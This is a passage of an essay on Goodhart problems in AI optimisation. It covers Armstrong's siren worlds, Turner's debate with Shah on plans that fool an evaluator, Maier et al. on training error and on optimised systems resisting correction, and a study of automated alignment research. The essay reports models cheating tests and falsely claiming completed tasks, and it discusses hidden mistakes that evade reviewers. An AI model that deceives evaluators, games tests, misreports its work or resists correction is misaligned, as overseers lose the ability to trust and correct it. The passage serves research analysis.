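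The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it replaces a question about probability tails with one people can discuss. They can ask whether the objective leaves out anything, such as freedom or friendship, whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain. The result still concerns only where the search ends up, and Neth stresses that it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

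### Futures that only look good

As a modest safeguard, Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things get worse, then stopping and building a better proxy. This requires people to notice that things are getting worse. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a search in which people would not notice.

He first imagines an evil AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people, who then decide whether to create them. People judge each world by their *inspection criteria*, which include their values and every measurement, question and trick they use to examine it. A whole world is far more complicated than any inspection, so the AI can design a *siren world*, which passes the inspection but hides enormous suffering where nobody checks.

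No evil AI is needed, because a search through all possible worlds will come across siren worlds if they are possible. Even if good worlds outnumber them, because being happy seems easier than faking happiness while suffering, the search returns the world that scores highest on inspection. Armstrong expects this to be a *marketing world*, where everything serves to impress the inspector. A world of puppets that display happiness all day might score higher than a world of really happy people, who don't spend all day proving it. Extra checks don't solve this, because the search then favours worlds that pass those checks too.

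Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. Suppose one world in 10^9 is good and passes inspection, while one in 10^15 is a fake that scores higher than any good world. (Nobody knows the real frequencies.)

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random worlds | Almost certainly nothing acceptable |
| Best of 10^12 | A good world, with a 0.1% chance of a fake |
| Best of 10^16 | Almost certainly a fake |
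| First acceptable world found | A good world, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fake |

A commenter suggested the last method. It works only if fakes are much rarer than good worlds that pass. A search for the best world can fail even when fakes are that rare.

Armstrong also proposes searching only among worlds that people could reach through a few important choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million, which is probably too few to include a marketing world. The restriction fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

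Another commenter objected that nobody has the computing power to search possible universes. Armstrong answered that the same problem could arise if an AI simulated the consequences of one plan and asked people to approve it. That case is much closer to real systems. Its danger depends on how the AI chose the plan, since a plan picked at random wouldn't be especially likely to fool anyone.

### Turner's objection

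Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that an AI searching all plans for the one rated highest would find a plan that fools the evaluator. He thinks it was a mistake to want such an AI. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, he describes evaluation that no input can fool as "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

Turner considers an AI that people build to get diamonds, which seeks plans that a very smart person would expect to produce many of them. The AI's objective is the person's estimate rather than the number of diamonds, so a plan whose wording confuses the person into giving an enormous estimate satisfies it. Turner put the chance that people will fail to build an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent AI at about 95%, and at about 90% even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the AI.

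His alternative is an AI that cares about diamonds directly. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, so he gains from any trick that deceives her. The other wants to work hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that the conversation will distract him during maths, so he walks away. This child compares a few plans and picks one that seems likely to help, but he doesn't search all conceivable plans for the one he would rate highest.

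An agent that wants diamonds also has a reason to avoid ranking every possible plan. If it understands the optimiser's curse, it can predict that this search would turn up a plan that fools its own judgement and produces no diamonds, so it will use a different method. An AI that wants high evaluations has no such reason, because a plan that fools the evaluator succeeds by its standards.

Turner offers human affection as evidence that values don't have to be perfect. He cares about his brother without having a flawless definition of his brother's interests. He doesn't believe that becoming far more intelligent would make him ruin his brother's life by exploiting errors in his definition. The argument that any imperfection leads to disaster implies that it would, so he concludes that the argument proves too much.

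Turner's objection is about what an AI seeks when it plans, so developers can still score its behaviour in training. He argues that rewards change a network's habits of thought but don't necessarily make it seek rewards. He also concedes that an evaluator could be secure if it approved only a short list of plans that people had already written, but the difficulty arises with plans that people could not have found.

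### The replies

Rohin Shah replied that Turner had compared a flawed version of one approach with a perfect version of the other. The mother could also fail to teach her child the value she intends. Her child might come to love difficulty, and take harder and harder courses while getting worse and worse grades. Similarly, if developers accidentally reward an AI for making pictures of diamonds, it may come to value the pictures and use all its intelligence to pursue them. A fair comparison would weigh the risk that an AI tricks its evaluator against the risk that its values differ from the intended ones.

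Shah also thought an evaluator need only be robust enough that this particular AI can't exploit its errors. He doubted that considering only two or three plans is safe in itself, because something must have selected those plans from all the others.

Turner answered that an evaluator that hugely overrates a single plan is enough to ruin a search of all plans, while a value can be missing in some situations, or slightly wrong, and still guide most decisions well. Shah gave a case in which the difference between these errors seems to shrink. Suppose an AI that truly values diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in them. It has to decide whether the results still count as diamonds, and its search for efficiency keeps pushing it towards borderline cases.

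Other commenters said competition might lead developers to build an AI that searches harder anyway, if it gets better results. Turner expected it to get worse results, because an AI that searches all plans must also spend effort defending itself against its own search. One commenter pointed out that people already think the way Turner recommends, yet they still invent cults and destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come up with dangerous ideas just as often. Turner said this made him think such ideas were more common than he had assumed.

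Turner's objection is strong against the second step of the Goodhart argument. A capable AI need not search every plan for the highest U, so that step describes only one possible design. The first step still stands, because the AI's values may differ from V. The dispute is now whether training can produce values close enough to the intended ones, and whether powerful planning can avoid searching for plans that exploit the remaining difference. Human affection is limited evidence on both points, because no person has been as intelligent or powerful as the AI in question.

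### What training can guarantee

Even with a perfect objective, training has a further problem. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticise the common belief that a trained model satisfies its objective, in the sense that no possible model would score better across all the situations the trained model will meet in use. They give three reasons why training falls short: the network may be unable to represent the best model (*approximation error*), the training data may differ from real use (*estimation error*), and the training procedure may stop before it finds the best network for the data (*optimisation error*).

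The central claim is correct, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee an exact optimum. But it establishes only that a model is imperfect, and the harm from a search depends on how large the model's error is. An image classifier counts as imperfect whether it makes one avoidable mistake in a billion pictures or is wrong half the time.

Maier and colleagues also seem to be wrong about one detail of the proof, that none of the three errors can be negative. Suppose the average loss in real use (lower is better) is 0.10 for the best possible model, 0.12 for the best model the network can represent, and 0.20 for the model that fits the training data best. A developer who stops training early may get a model with a loss of 0.15. The approximation error is then 0.02, the estimation error 0.08 and the optimisation error −0.05. Stopping early helped because further training would have fitted quirks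 of the data. The model's loss is still 0.05 above the best possible, so the main claim holds.

They argue that the objective will also be misspecified, and that strong optimisation will plausibly turn the mismatch into active harm. In the models they cite, this happens when errors have heavier tails than true values. Nobody can measure those tails because nobody can write down the true goal, and they treat the harmful case as the plausible default. Not knowing how heavy the tails are is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are heavy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors.

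Maier and colleagues also expect highly optimised systems to resist correction, since staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. They conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's size. By their own argument, however, nobody can know in advance where optimisation starts to do harm. A limit could therefore be too loose to prevent harm or much tighter than necessary, and they give no method for choosing one.

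Their first claim also weakens part of the case for the curse. If training doesn't reliably produce a model that satisfies the objective, it may not produce one that searches for the highest U either. This partly supports Turner's view that training an AI with rewards need not make it want rewards, but it doesn't ensure that the AI will want what people want.

### AI systems that research alignment

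Some researchers hope that AI systems will solve these problems themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The work leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy that generation, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

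Much of the research has no clear standard of success, and people judge it unreliably. For example, a researcher may have to decide what a test of honesty in a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Agents that learn from human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones reviewers miss, as in Armstrong's marketing worlds.

Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 mistakes that reviewers can see and ten that they can't. Training removes 95 of the visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones, so the total falls from 110 to 15 while the share that is hidden rises from 9% to 67%. The higher share doesn't by itself make the research worse, but it makes clean-looking reports a poor guide to how many hidden mistakes are left. The research gets worse if training also turns visible mistakes into hidden ones, or if agents write so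 many reports that reviewers have to rush.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect hidden mistakes. An agent may make errors that no person would, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Agents may also start inventing the measures of alignment that later agents optimise, so a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that uses it.

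Even correct studies can lead to a wrong overall assessment if their failures are correlated, as the failures of separately written versions of a program can be. Suppose ten studies all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss a hidden objective. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, even if it would be far smaller with independent failures. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions.

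These are arguments, and the paper's evidence for them is much weaker. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models can produce misleading work when a task is too hard, but the testers could recognise the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. These results therefore don't show whether training concentrates mistakes where reviewers miss them.

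They propose experiments that would come closer. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with the help of other agents. Researchers could also give agents problems that people have solved since the agents' training data ended, so that the right answers are known. To test the claim directly, researchers would have reviewers check such work before and after the agents train on human approval, then count the mistakes the reviewers miss each time.
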